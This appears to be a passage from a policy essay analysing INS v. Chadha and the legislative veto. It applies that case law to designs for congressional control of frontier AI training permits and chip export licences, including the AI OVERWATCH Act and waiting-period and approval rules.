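Immigration law let the Attorney General suspend a deportation if the person had lived in the country for seven years, had good moral character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge, acting for the Attorney General, found that Chadha met all three conditions. But the law also required the Attorney General to report every suspension to Congress, and either house could overturn one by passing a resolution before the end of its next session. If neither house acted, the person could stay.

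Congress did nothing for a year and a half. On 12 December 1975, a week before its deadline to act, the chair of the House immigration subcommittee, Representative Eilberg, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others. Eilberg told the House that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and felt that these six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. The House passed the resolution four days later without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Eilberg appears to have obscured that the resolution would overturn the Attorney General's decision.

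This was formally a veto by one house of Congress, but in practice a committee chose the six names and the House accepted its choices. The resolution never went to the Senate or the President, and an immigration judge then ordered Chadha deported. Chadha challenged the law. The immigration service agreed with him that it was unconstitutional but kept enforcing it until a court told it to stop, so the two houses of Congress had to defend the veto themselves. Seven of the nine justices ruled for Chadha.

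### How the majority reasoned

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the seven. He accepted that the veto was convenient and might be useful, but held that this could not make it valid if the Constitution did not allow it.

Burger began with the text of Article I, which gives all legislative power to a Congress of two houses and requires every bill to pass both and go to the President. The framers also required any "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs the agreement of both houses to go to the President, because James Madison feared that Congress would avoid the President by calling a bill something else. The framers wanted the President's veto to protect the executive from Congress and the public from hasty laws, and two houses to give each measure separate study and debate. Burger concluded that Congress can make law only by "a single, finely wrought and exhaustively considered,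 procedure".

He then had to show that the House had been making law, since Congress does many things that don't need the President's signature. His test was whether the vote was meant to change, and did change, the "legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside Congress. The vote met that test because Chadha could have stayed in the country without it, and the Attorney General had to deport him once it passed. Without the veto clause, Congress could have forced that result only by passing a law.

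Burger also rejected the idea that Congress had kept part of the power it delegated. Congress had chosen to let the Attorney General decide these cases, and it was bound by that choice until it changed the law. Finally, he pointed to four powers that the Constitution lets one house use alone. The House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, approve appointments and approve treaties. Because the framers had written out those exceptions carefully, Burger saw no reason to infer another.

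### Powell's narrower ground and White's dissent

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority's reasoning was too broad, because it would apparently invalidate every legislative veto. In his view, the House had acted like a court. It decided that six named people failed a legal standard, but it was not bound by fixed rules and gave them no right to a lawyer or a hearing before an impartial tribunal. The only check on legislators is political, and Powell thought that check works best when they make general rules and poorly when they decide one person's case.

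Justice Byron White, dissenting, made the best case for the veto. He argued that Congress cannot write laws detailed enough to cover every situation, so without a veto it must either leave serious problems alone or hand real lawmaking to unelected officials. White also argued that a house makes no new law when it vetoes something, just as the President makes none by vetoing a bill. Agencies already issue rules with the force of law without a vote in either house, and White found it hard to see why Congress could delegate that power but not keep a check on it. He also objected that the Court had picked an unusually bad example of a veto and used it to strike down nearly 200 provisions on subjects from war powers to energy.

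White was right about the ruling's reach. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed lower-court decisions against a one-house veto over natural gas pricing and a two-house veto over the Federal Trade Commission, which was then an independent regulator. A federal appeals court had already rejected a committee veto in 1982. If the House and Senate together cannot block an agency without the President, a committee cannot either.

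### Applying the test to a training run

Suppose a law requires a permit from the Secretary of Commerce for any frontier training run, and gives a House committee thirty days to cancel each permit. If the Secretary signs a permit and the committee cancels it, the company loses its legal right to start the run. This clearly violates *Chadha*, because the committee has changed the rights of someone outside Congress without the rest of the House, the Senate or the President.

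Having the permit take effect only once the committee approves it does not help. The committee could argue that a refusal alters nobody's rights, because it leaves the company where it was, but an approval would still make a forbidden training run lawful by the vote of a committee alone. The Congressional Research Service counts both committee disapproval and required committee approval as legislative vetoes.

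Burger's reasoning would also bar a committee from vetoing a training run at a federal laboratory, as well as one at a private company. He included the Attorney General and other officials among the people whose duties the House had changed.

A committee veto over individual runs would also fail Powell's narrower test, because the committee would be deciding whether one named company had met a legal standard. That company's competitors might employ people in committee members' districts. A veto over general rules, such as the compute threshold, would avoid Powell's objection but not the majority's.

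Lower courts have warned against taking Burger's test too literally. A congressional subpoena changes its recipient's legal duties, yet nobody thinks it needs the President's signature. A committee can therefore demand a company's documents about a planned training run, though it cannot forbid the run.

### What Congress tried next

After 1983, Congress looked for ways to keep some control without a formal veto by a house or committee. The Congressional Research Service describes the main cases, and most designs for an AI committee resemble one of them.

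In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer answerable to Congress cannot execute the laws, because that would amount to a congressional veto. The case concerned a deficit-reduction law that had the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and whom Congress can remove, determine budget cuts that the President had to carry out. A revived Office of Technology Assessment, which Senator Van Hollen wants, could therefore study training runs and advise on them, but Congress could not have it issue or refuse the permits.

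When Congress transferred Washington's two airports to a new regional authority in 1986, it created a Board of Review that could overrule the authority's directors. The board consisted of nine members of Congress, most of them from the transport and appropriations committees. The law described them as serving "in their individual capacities" and representing the airports' users. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck the board down for violating the separation of powers, although the board had voted not to veto the plan that led to the lawsuit. An AI licensing board with a few seats for legislators and a veto over permits would very likely fail for the same reason.

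Congress responded by replacing the airport board's veto with a power to make recommendations. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would supply lists of candidates for the board. Candidates no longer had to be members of Congress, although eight of the nine board members still were. If the directors rejected a recommendation, they had to report to Congress and wait up to 60 days before acting. In *Hechinger* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this version too. It was most concerned that the board could choose when to impose a delay, and the directors could not override it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Congress abolished the board in 1996.

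Two other appeals courts have nevertheless upheld a delay that involves an arm of Congress. Under a 1984 law, a company that loses a bid for a government contract can protest to the Comptroller General. The protest generally freezes the contract during the review, originally for up to 90 working days. In *Ameron* (1986) and *Lear Siegler* (1988), the courts accepted this because the freeze had a time limit, the agency could proceed anyway for urgent reasons, and the Comptroller General could only recommend a result. The court in *Hechinger* distinguished these cases partly because a company's protest starts the freeze, whereas the airport board could start a delay whenever it liked.

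| Design for AI | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A committee or house cancels a permit | *Chadha* | Invalid |
| An office answerable to Congress issues or refuses permits | *Bowsher* | Invalid |
| Legislators sit on a board that can veto permits | Washington airports case | Invalid |
| A congressional board can pause a permit when it chooses | *Hechinger* | Probably invalid |
| An outsider's protest pauses a permit for a fixed time, and the Secretary can override the pause | *Ameron* and *Lear Siegler* | Possibly valid |

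The last row shows the most Congress could reasonably hope for from these cases. For example, a safety group might protest a permit to the Comptroller General and delay a training run for three months, unless the Secretary found a pressing reason to let it start. But the two favourable rulings involved the government's own contracts. A judge might be less tolerant of a congressional officer delaying a private company's work, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on this kind of delay.

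### A cryptographic key or a contract

No court has decided whether legislators can hold a cryptographic key to AI chips, or whether a company can grant a committee a veto by contract. The answers here are inferences from the cases above.

If Congress required AI chips that can't start a large training run without a committee's digital signature, as in the designs for chips that need several signatures, the committee could block a run without passing a resolution or canceling a permit. Its lawyers could argue that the company kept every legal right it had before and that a member had merely declined to sign.

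This argument would probably fail. Burger asked whether an action was legislative in its "character and effect", whatever its form. Here, a statute would force the company to use locked chips, and a committee's refusal would stop the run from starting. Deciding when to sign would also require judgement under a statute, which *Bowsher* reserves for the executive. Requiring any two of the three signatures would remove the committee's veto but would not solve the problem, because the committee would still take part in approving each run.

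However, a key would be harder to ignore than an ordinary veto. Officials can ignore an unconstitutional resolution the day a committee passes it, but if the committee refuses to sign with its key, the chips stay locked until somebody changes them or a court orders the committee to hand the key over. A company could win its case and still lose months or years. Chadha waited more than six years after his deportation order for the Supreme Court's decision.

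A contract giving a committee a veto is more likely to hold up than a statute. *Chadha* limits how Congress can use public power, but a company can generally let anyone influence its own decisions. If a developer freely promised not to start a training run without a committee's agreement, any limit on the developer's freedom would come from its own promise rather than an act of Congress.

The company could easily withdraw a promise it made freely. If it did, the committee would have to go to court, and a judge might well refuse to enforce a legislative committee's veto. The committee might also need authority from its house, or from a statute, to make the agreement at all. If the government demanded the promise in return for a permit or a federal contract, the arrangement would look much more like the airport board, whose veto came with a federal transfer of the airports.

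Giving the key or the contract to individual members of Congress could also violate the Constitution's bar on their holding another federal office at the same time. The Supreme Court did not need to decide whether the airport board broke that rule, so the objection could still be raised against any legislator who serves as a keyholder. A contract could probably safely provide only for voluntary consultation, which might still influence a company that wanted to stay on good terms with Congress.

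### What is left when a court removes the veto

The greater danger for Congress may be that a court strikes down the veto and leaves the rest of the law in force. Courts call a provision severable if they can remove it this way. In *Chadha*, the immigration law contained a clause saving the rest of the act if any part was invalid, and Burger thought the system for suspending deportations could work without the veto. The Attorney General therefore kept the power to suspend deportations, and Congress lost its power to object without passing a law.

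Justice William Rehnquist, who also dissented, would have struck down the power along with the veto, because he thought that keeping the power alone gave the Attorney General complete discretion over deportations, which Congress had repeatedly refused to grant. Courts have mostly followed Burger. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court again severed a veto from the rest of a law, this time on airline deregulation. But that same year, an appeals court held in *City of New Haven v. United States* that the President's power to delay certain spending was invalid along with the one-house veto attached to it.

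The effect on an AI law could be severe. Imagine an act with three parts:

1. Nobody may start a training run above 10²⁶ operations without a permit.
2. The Secretary of Commerce may grant permits.
3. A House committee may cancel a permit within thirty days.

Suppose many members vote for the act only because it lets the committee cancel permits. The Secretary then grants a permit to a company close to the White House, and the committee cancels it. The company sues and wins. If the court strikes down only the committee's power to cancel, the Secretary can grant that permit and every later one without the committee, and can still refuse permits to the company's rivals. To take the power back, Congress would have to pass a new law. The President would probably veto it, so its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses.

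Congress could not solve this by having an independent commission issue the permits. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision expressly overruled the 1935 precedent that courts had used to protect members of such commissions from dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own functions (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). That exception would cover an office that advises Congress on AI but not one that licenses companies.

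The Congressional Research Service suggests including a severability or inseverability clause in the act to tell courts whether Congress wants the rest of the law to survive if a court strikes down the veto. This choice matters a great deal for a training permit, because the permit requirement could either be struck down with the veto or stay in force without it.

| What falls | Position of a company that wants to train above the threshold |
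|---|---|
| The committee veto | Needs only the Secretary's permit |
| The veto and the Secretary's power to grant permits | Cannot lawfully train until Congress passes a new law |
| The whole act | Needs no permission |

A badly worded clause could end regulation altogether, even though legislators only wanted to keep the Secretary from deciding alone. Cautious legislators would choose the option in the second row. Under a clause of this kind in the airports law, if a court stopped the Board of Review from acting, the authority could not take any action that the board was supposed to review.

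This would also change who had a reason to sue. A company that wanted to train would gain nothing by defeating the veto, since it still could not get a permit, but opponents of the run might gain a good deal. The plaintiffs in the airports case, for example, were local people worried about noise and pollution who wanted to stop the expansion plan. But such a clause would freeze every large run in the country until Congress agreed on a replacement. Courts also treat these clauses as evidence of what Congress intended, so a judge might not follow one exactly.

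Despite *Chadha*, Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes between the decision and the end of 2013, although that count appears to include provisions that it renews every year. Agencies sometimes obey committee vetoes to protect their funding, not because the law requires it. It would be unwise to assume that an agency would always do so when the power at stake is as valuable as licensing frontier AI.

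### The case for overruling *Chadha*

Postell, who teaches politics at Hillsdale College, argues in a February 2026 paper that the Supreme Court should reconsider INS v. Chadha. He objects to Burger's definition of legislation. If the House was making law when it changed Chadha's legal rights, then the Attorney General should also have been making law when he changed them. But under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress is not supposed to give its lawmaking power to anyone else.

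The Supreme Court rarely enforces the nondelegation doctrine, and usually treats agency decisions as something other than legislation. If they are not legislation, Postell argues, then a vote to reverse one is not legislation either, and does not need the approval of the other house or the President. He would prefer the Court to enforce the doctrine, but argues that if it will not, consistency requires it to permit the legislative veto.

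Postell thinks the moment is right because courts have changed how they review agencies. In 1984, the year after *Chadha*, the Court decided *Chevron*, which came to mean that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 and acknowledged that many vague laws give agencies discretion. Postell argues that Congress granted much of this discretion on the understanding that it could veto the results.

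Burger answered the comparison with agencies in a footnote that Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated in 2025. He argued that an agency's decision may resemble lawmaking, but the agency is carrying out a statute, and courts can stop it if it goes beyond the statute's terms. Postell calls this circular, because it classifies the same decision as executive or legislative depending on who makes it. Postell has a point about the label, but the decisions differ in practice, because an immigration judge had to apply three conditions to Chadha and consider evidence, while the House could vote against him for any reason or none.

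Antonin Scalia made a different objection in 1976, ten years before he joined the Court. He argued that once Congress gives a decision to the executive, vetoing the result amounts to executing the law, which is not Congress's job. If he was right, a veto would be unconstitutional even if it is not legislation. Postell replies that an agency applying a vague law fills in its details, and that Congress can do the same without passing a new law. Scalia also doubted that the veto would be very useful, since Congress had little time or inclination to review what agencies did. Scholars still disagree about its usefulness. Some blame *Chadha* for the growth of presidential power, while others think Congress has found adequate ways around the ruling.

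Postell's argument challenges Burger's reasoning more effectively than it supports a veto for an AI committee. He defends resolutions by one or both houses and says little about committees acting alone. Even if the Court adopted his view, Powell's objection to legislators judging individual cases would remain, as would *Bowsher* and the airports decision. The House or Senate might then regain a veto over the general rules for training runs while a committee still had none over a particular company's run.

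### Whether the justices are reconsidering

The Supreme Court recently heard a case about tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act originally contained a legislative veto, which let the two houses end an emergency without the President's signature. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

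According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the argument on 5 November 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked how Congress could ever take back a power it had given away, since few presidents would sign the bill. Solicitor General John Sauer replied that the law had once contained a two-house veto, which the Court held unconstitutional in *Chadha*. Gorsuch called the result a "one-way ratchet" that moved power towards the executive. Sauer pointed out that Congress had voted in 2023 to end the COVID emergency and that the President had agreed, but Gorsuch noted that this still required the President's consent.

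Justice Amy Coney Barrett returned to the point within weeks, during the argument in *Slaughter*. She asked whether the loss of the legislative veto had turned independent agencies into something Congress never intended (Blackman, 2025, *Firings, and Tariffs, and Trump, Oh My!*). She said she did not know the answer and had only just thought of the question.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the 1977 law did not authorise tariffs. Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, again stressed how hard it is for Congress to recover a power but, according to Postell, did not mention *Chadha*. Kavanaugh, in dissent, pointed to Congress's control of money and its ability to pass new laws, and did not discuss the legislative veto. Gorsuch wanted judges to require clear authorisation before accepting that Congress has given the President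 a major power. That could help Congress if a president used a vague old law to claim control over AI training, but it would not help a committee whose members had clearly authorised the permits and then lost their veto over them.

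## Waiting periods and votes by the whole Congress

After *Chadha*, Congress still has two lawful ways to check a decision it has delegated to the executive. It can make officials wait while members review the decision, and it can pass a bill about the decision, which goes to the President like any other bill. Statutes combine the two in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if Congress does nothing. That default would determine whether many training runs could proceed, since Congress often fails to act even when most members have a view.

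### Notice and delay

A report-and-wait requirement makes an agency tell Congress what it plans to do and then wait a set time before doing it. The Supreme Court approved of such delays in 1941 and again in *Chadha*, so a thirty-day wait before a training permit takes effect would have strong legal support. Congress can choose which days count and what a company may do in the meantime. It might, for example, let the company install chips and run small tests but not begin the main training run.

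The law is less settled when action by Congress can lengthen the waiting period. The Congressional Research Service cites the Russia Sanctions Review Act of 2017, which sets a default wait of thirty days for certain changes to sanctions. If both houses pass a resolution against the change, the wait continues while the President decides whether to sign it. A veto extends the wait again to give Congress time to try to override it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this kind of extension. A critic could argue that Congress is prolonging a legal restriction without the President's signature, which resembles what *Chadha* forbids. A defender could answer that the extra delay is short and only allows the constitutional process to finish.

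If a thirty-day waiting period can't be extended, both houses have to pass their resolution by about day eighteen to be sure of the President's answer before the period ends. The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, which can span twelve calendar days. The houses have to act even earlier to leave time to override a veto before the company starts training.

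### Why disapproval needs two-thirds

A waiting period is usually paired with a joint resolution of disapproval, which both houses pass and send to the President to stop the action. A President whose own Commerce Secretary has granted a permit will normally veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Either 34 senators, about 6 per cent of the members of Congress, or 146 representatives can therefore save the permit.

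The 2019 border emergency is a good test because opposition to the President's action was broad and public. That February, President Trump declared a national emergency on the Mexican border, partly to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Under the two-house veto that Congress had before *Chadha*, the first two votes would have ended the emergency. Both houses voted to end it again that September, but Trump vetoed that resolution too, and his veto stood.

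The Congressional Research Service lists four situations in which disapproval can still work: a new President dislikes what the last one did, the agency is outside the President's policy control, the President decides that a veto would be too politically damaging, or opposition is large enough to override a veto. Congress has mostly relied on the first when using the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law for overturning agency rules. A change of President would help against a lax rule on AI training but not much against a particular training run, which would usually be over before the new President took office. Since *Slaughter*, fewer agencies are safely outside the President's control.

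### What changes when Congress has to approve

Under an approval rule, a training run cannot go ahead until both houses pass a joint resolution permitting it and the President signs it. The President's veto loses most of its importance because the proposal came from the President's own administration. If either house rejects the resolution or never votes on it, the run stays unlawful.

| If every member votes | Disapproval rule | Approval rule |
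|---|---|---|
| Needed to stop a run the President supports | 67 senators and 290 representatives | A majority against in either house, or no vote at all |
| Needed to let it go ahead | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 51 senators (or 50 and the Vice President) and 218 representatives |
| Result if Congress does nothing | The run goes ahead after the wait | The run does not go ahead |

These approval figures assume that the Senate has limited debate in advance. Under its ordinary rules, ending debate takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could block a training run that a majority wanted.

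Approval rules have other drawbacks. Congress may favour a run but not find time to vote on it, and an agency that sends many proposals takes up a lot of floor time. Some statutes reduce these problems by combining the two procedures. The action can go ahead when the waiting period ends unless Congress disapproves, but Congress can also end the wait early by voting to approve it.

Under the law on nuclear cooperation with other countries, an agreement that meets all the statutory safeguards takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress disapproves it, but Congress must approve any agreement that the President has exempted from a safeguard. An AI statute could copy this by letting a training run that had passed every required safety test proceed after a wait, and requiring Congress to approve any run that needed an exemption. Congress would then focus on the doubtful cases, although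 this would depend heavily on who decided whether a run had passed.

### A committee that does nothing

A committee cannot veto a permit, but each house normally sends a resolution to a committee before voting on it. The committee can keep the resolution from a vote unless a rule forces its release. The effect depends on the kind of resolution.

| | Members can force the resolution out | Members cannot force it out |
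|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | The committee can only advise and briefly delay | The committee can protect the run |
| Approval | The committee can only advise and briefly delay | The committee can block the run |

The bottom right-hand cell comes closest to the committee veto that *Chadha* ruled out. The committee never schedules a vote, so it doesn't have to pass a resolution or cancel a permit. Because the chair largely controls the schedule, one person may be able to do this.

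Congress often writes expedited procedures into a statute to keep resolutions from stalling. These procedures can require leaders to introduce the resolution, fix its wording, give the committee a deadline, limit debate and ban amendments. Under the Congressional Review Act, thirty senators can sign a petition to take a disapproval resolution away from a committee that has held it for twenty days. The Congressional Record for June 2026 prints one such petition, which removed a resolution from the Senate's health and labour committee. The Act has no such procedure for the House.

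But these procedures are weaker than the rest of a statute. The Constitution lets each house make its own rules, and laws with expedited procedures usually state that either house can change those procedures later without new legislation. In March 2025 House Republicans used this power to avoid a vote on the emergencies behind President Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The National Emergencies Act gave the committee a deadline in calendar days, so the House adopted a rule declaring that no day in the rest of that year's session counted as a calendar day for this purpose. A majority that wanted to let an AI committee delay an approval resolution could do something similar, even if the statute set a deadline.

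Each chamber can also bypass a committee that defies it. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to discharge a bill from committee, and the leadership can bring a bill to the floor through the Rules Committee. Senate leaders can put a measure on the calendar without sending it to a committee. A committee could therefore block a training run only while the majority in its chamber, or at least the leadership, tolerated it. The committee would still have considerable power, because leaders often prefer to let a committee take the blame for a bill that divides their party.

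### The argument over the REINS Act

Nobody knows for certain whether the courts would accept an approval rule. Most of the debate has concerned the REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny), a bill the House has passed more than once but Congress has never enacted. It would keep any major agency rule from taking effect until Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The Congressional Research Service sets out the arguments on both sides. In 2013 the law professor Jonathan Adler emphasised that a joint resolution goes through both houses and to the President, which is all that *Chadha* formally requires. Jonathan Siegel discussed another defence the same year, that the Act would take away the agencies' power to issue major rules and leave them only a power to propose them. If one house then refused a proposal, the law would stay as it was, as it does when any bill fails.

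Ronald Levin argued in 2015 that this was in effect a one-house veto, since either house could block a rule by refusing to approve it. Opponents also doubt that major rules would really be proposals, because agencies would still have to write them under the same procedures as other rules, and courts might still review them in the same way.

The defenders seem to have the stronger formal argument, but the objection is serious where an agency already has a power and Congress adds its own consent as a condition. AI training is an easier case because no official currently has a general power to license it. Congress could prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and let the Secretary of Commerce only recommend exceptions. A recommendation would not give a company the right to train, so no company would lose a right if a committee ignored it. If the statute instead let the Secretary grant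 a permit after a full hearing, but suspended the permit until Congress agreed, the committee's silence would look much more like a veto.

An outright prohibition would also keep the Secretary from gaining sole control if a court struck down the approval procedure. Justice Powell's worry about legislators judging individual cases would carry less weight, because Congress already passes private bills that grant relief to a named person or company, and these go through both houses and the President. A company stopped by a law that named it might still claim that Congress was punishing it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that claim from Kaspersky, a Russian software company, in 2018 and from TikTok in 2024, after each challenged a law aimed at it.

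### Fifty years of arms sales

Arms sales provide the longest record of Congress reviewing individual decisions. The President must notify Congress before a major sale and then wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand (Kerr 2024, *Arms Sales*). Congress can stop the sale by joint resolution during that time, or pass an ordinary law to block or change it at any point until delivery.

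Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a disapproval resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* counts 274 attempts since 1974. Of these, 172 were concurrent resolutions, which do not go to the President and which the law relied on before *Chadha*, and 102 were joint resolutions. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) puts the total at about 300 by March 2026, none of them successful.

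Congress came closest to blocking a sale in 1986, when both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia and President Reagan vetoed the resolution. Opposition in Congress led him to remove Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which had worried many senators, from the sale before the override vote. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed, and the sale went ahead.

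The President can also skip the review by certifying that an emergency requires the sale "in the national security interests of the United States", according to the statute as printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. In May 2019 the Trump administration cited a threat from Iran and used this waiver for 22 transfers worth about $8 billion, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Members of Congress had been holding up some of these transfers for months.

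The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers. The House took up three and passed them in July, but Trump vetoed them. No more than 46 senators voted to override any of the three vetoes. One override failed with 45 votes to 40, when it needed 57. Administrations of both parties have since used the waiver for sales to Israel, in December 2023 and March 2025.

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that the committees exercise most of their control before the formal notice, even though the review looks almost useless if judged by the formal votes alone. Since 1976 the department has told the relevant committees about planned sales in confidence, now usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and raise objections. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally does not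 send the formal notice until it has settled the matter with that member.

The hold is a committee veto by custom, and a minority member can use it as well as the chair. The executive respects holds because a public fight might embarrass a foreign buyer and Congress might otherwise tighten the law. However, no court would enforce a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Members could then only try to pass a joint resolution against the sales, which the president could veto with the support of 34 senators to sustain it.

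The same custom might not develop around AI permits even if Congress copied the statute. The State Department needs the committees' goodwill every year, and a foreign government can usually wait a few more weeks for its weapons. An administration that wanted a particular company to train a model quickly might be less willing to wait.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is close to copying this system for AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a far more powerful chip than it had previously permitted. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which his committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026.

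The bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to sell the most powerful chips to China, Russia and several other countries. For chips such as the H200, the department would have to send the proposed licence to two congressional committees at least thirty days before approving it. In June, Mast offered a full text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under that version, the department would have to name the buyer, state the number of chips and certify, with its analysis, that the sale would not help a hostile military, reduce the supply of chips to Americans or erode the US lead in computing power.

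Congress could stop a licence only by enacting a joint resolution within thirty days of the notice. Enactment requires the President's signature or a veto override, so the eighteen-day problem applies in full. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk describes the resolution in the House bill as "expedited", but the June text contains no expedited procedure. The House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking Committee could therefore protect a sale by not sending the resolution to the floor. From 10 July to 7 September the notice period doubles to sixty days, because members are away for much of the summer. The clause that doubles it does not mention the separate thirty-day deadline for the joint resolution, so, read literally, it would give Congress an extra month to study a summer sale without extending the time to block it.

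Unlike the arms sales law, the June text has no emergency waiver. Khawam thinks this is defensible because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require selling advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran.

In April, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version that also included thirty days' notice, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Banks got his bill into the Senate's defence bill in July. His version would ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US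 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that negotiators expected to release the final defence bill within days. It also reports that the measure still gave Congress thirty days to block licences for less advanced chips. The measure was not law as of 5 December.

The main policy objection, reported in Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), is that selling somewhat older chips keeps China dependent on American technology. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wanted the chip controls left out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a social media post that called the bill an attack on the President's authority. That constitutional complaint is fairly weak, because the Constitution gives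 Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, presidents control exports under laws that Congress wrote, and no court has struck down the arms sales review.

Khawam objects on more practical grounds that arms sales review depends on both sides wanting it to work, while Mast's bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose. Without confidential talks before the formal notice, members might have to allow a sale before they understood it or try to block it on incomplete information. He also prefers review to a flat ban on the best chips, because a ban can outlive the reasons for it if Congress never repeals it. An approval rule for training runs would have the same weakness.

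### Two AI bills that require approval

Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi's older House bill, the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, would bar exports of advanced AI chips to China unless the Commerce Secretary approved them and Congress then enacted a joint resolution "specifically approving such action". It has narrow exceptions for humanitarian purposes, US embassies and consulates, and repairs. The bill contains no timetable for Congress and no way to force a resolution out of committee, so a committee could block a sale indefinitely without holding a vote.

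The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would require congressional approval to change its definition of an advanced AI system, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would create a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI systems, and developers would have to take part before they could release one.

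This is probably the easiest kind of approval rule to defend. The Energy Secretary could not change the definition alone, and Congress would vote on a general rule rather than a company, and only rarely. But the threshold Congress first chose would stay in place unless Congress acted. If better training methods made models dangerous at 10²⁵ operations, a committee could keep them outside the programme by ignoring the Secretary's request to lower the threshold. If the Secretary wanted to raise it to spare the industry, inaction would preserve the existing safeguards. S. 2938 gives Congress no vote on whether a training run may begin.

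### Powers that expire

Congress can also grant a power for a limited time, so that officials need a new law to keep it. Because either house can refuse to renew the power, this gives legislators bargaining power, though they don't review individual decisions. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on large training runs, and some powers under that act were set to expire on 30 September 2026.

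The effect of an expiry date depends on which provisions expire. If a statute bans large runs and only the Secretary's power to propose or permit exceptions expires, the ban stays in place and companies have a strong reason to press for renewal. If the whole statute expires, companies can wait for the ban to end. Krishnamoorthi's whole bill would expire three years after enactment, and sales would then no longer need Congress's approval. An expiry date also loses some of its force when leaders put the renewal into a huge bill that few members are willing to vote down.

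### An approval rule for training runs

A statute that used these methods to give Congress real control over frontier training might read roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations unless Congress has approved it by joint resolution.
2. The Secretary of Commerce may propose a run, or a company's runs for the coming year, up to a stated number of operations. Party leaders introduce the resolution the next day.
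3. Committees have fifteen days to consider it. Each house then votes by day thirty, with limited debate and no amendments.
4. If Congress has not approved the proposal by day thirty, it lapses. The Secretary may submit it again.
5. In an emergency, the President may authorise a small, fixed part of the proposed computation before Congress votes.

If the Secretary could propose a year of runs together, Congress would save floor time, but members would learn less about each model. The cap on operations matters because, once the resolution is law, cancelling it takes another law, which the President could veto. The Secretary would therefore also need the power to suspend an approved run if tests during training went badly.

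The thirty-day deadline is the least secure part, since either house can change its own rules. The prohibition is much more secure because only another law can lift it, so the run would stay unlawful if the timetable broke down. Legislators who wanted a committee to have the final say could leave out the third clause. The committee could then stop a run by not reporting the resolution, for as long as its own house allowed. Any statute written this way would also let a committee block a safe run for reasons unrelated to safety.

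The emergency clause needs the most care. The REINS Act would let a major rule take effect for ninety days if the President declared an emergency. A frontier training run can be finished in ninety days, so the same exception for training runs could make Congress's vote pointless. A limit on computing operations would be safer than a limit on days. If the cap were a tenth of the proposed total, the company could start at once, but it would have to save a checkpoint and stop at the cap unless Congress had approved the rest.

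## Control through government money

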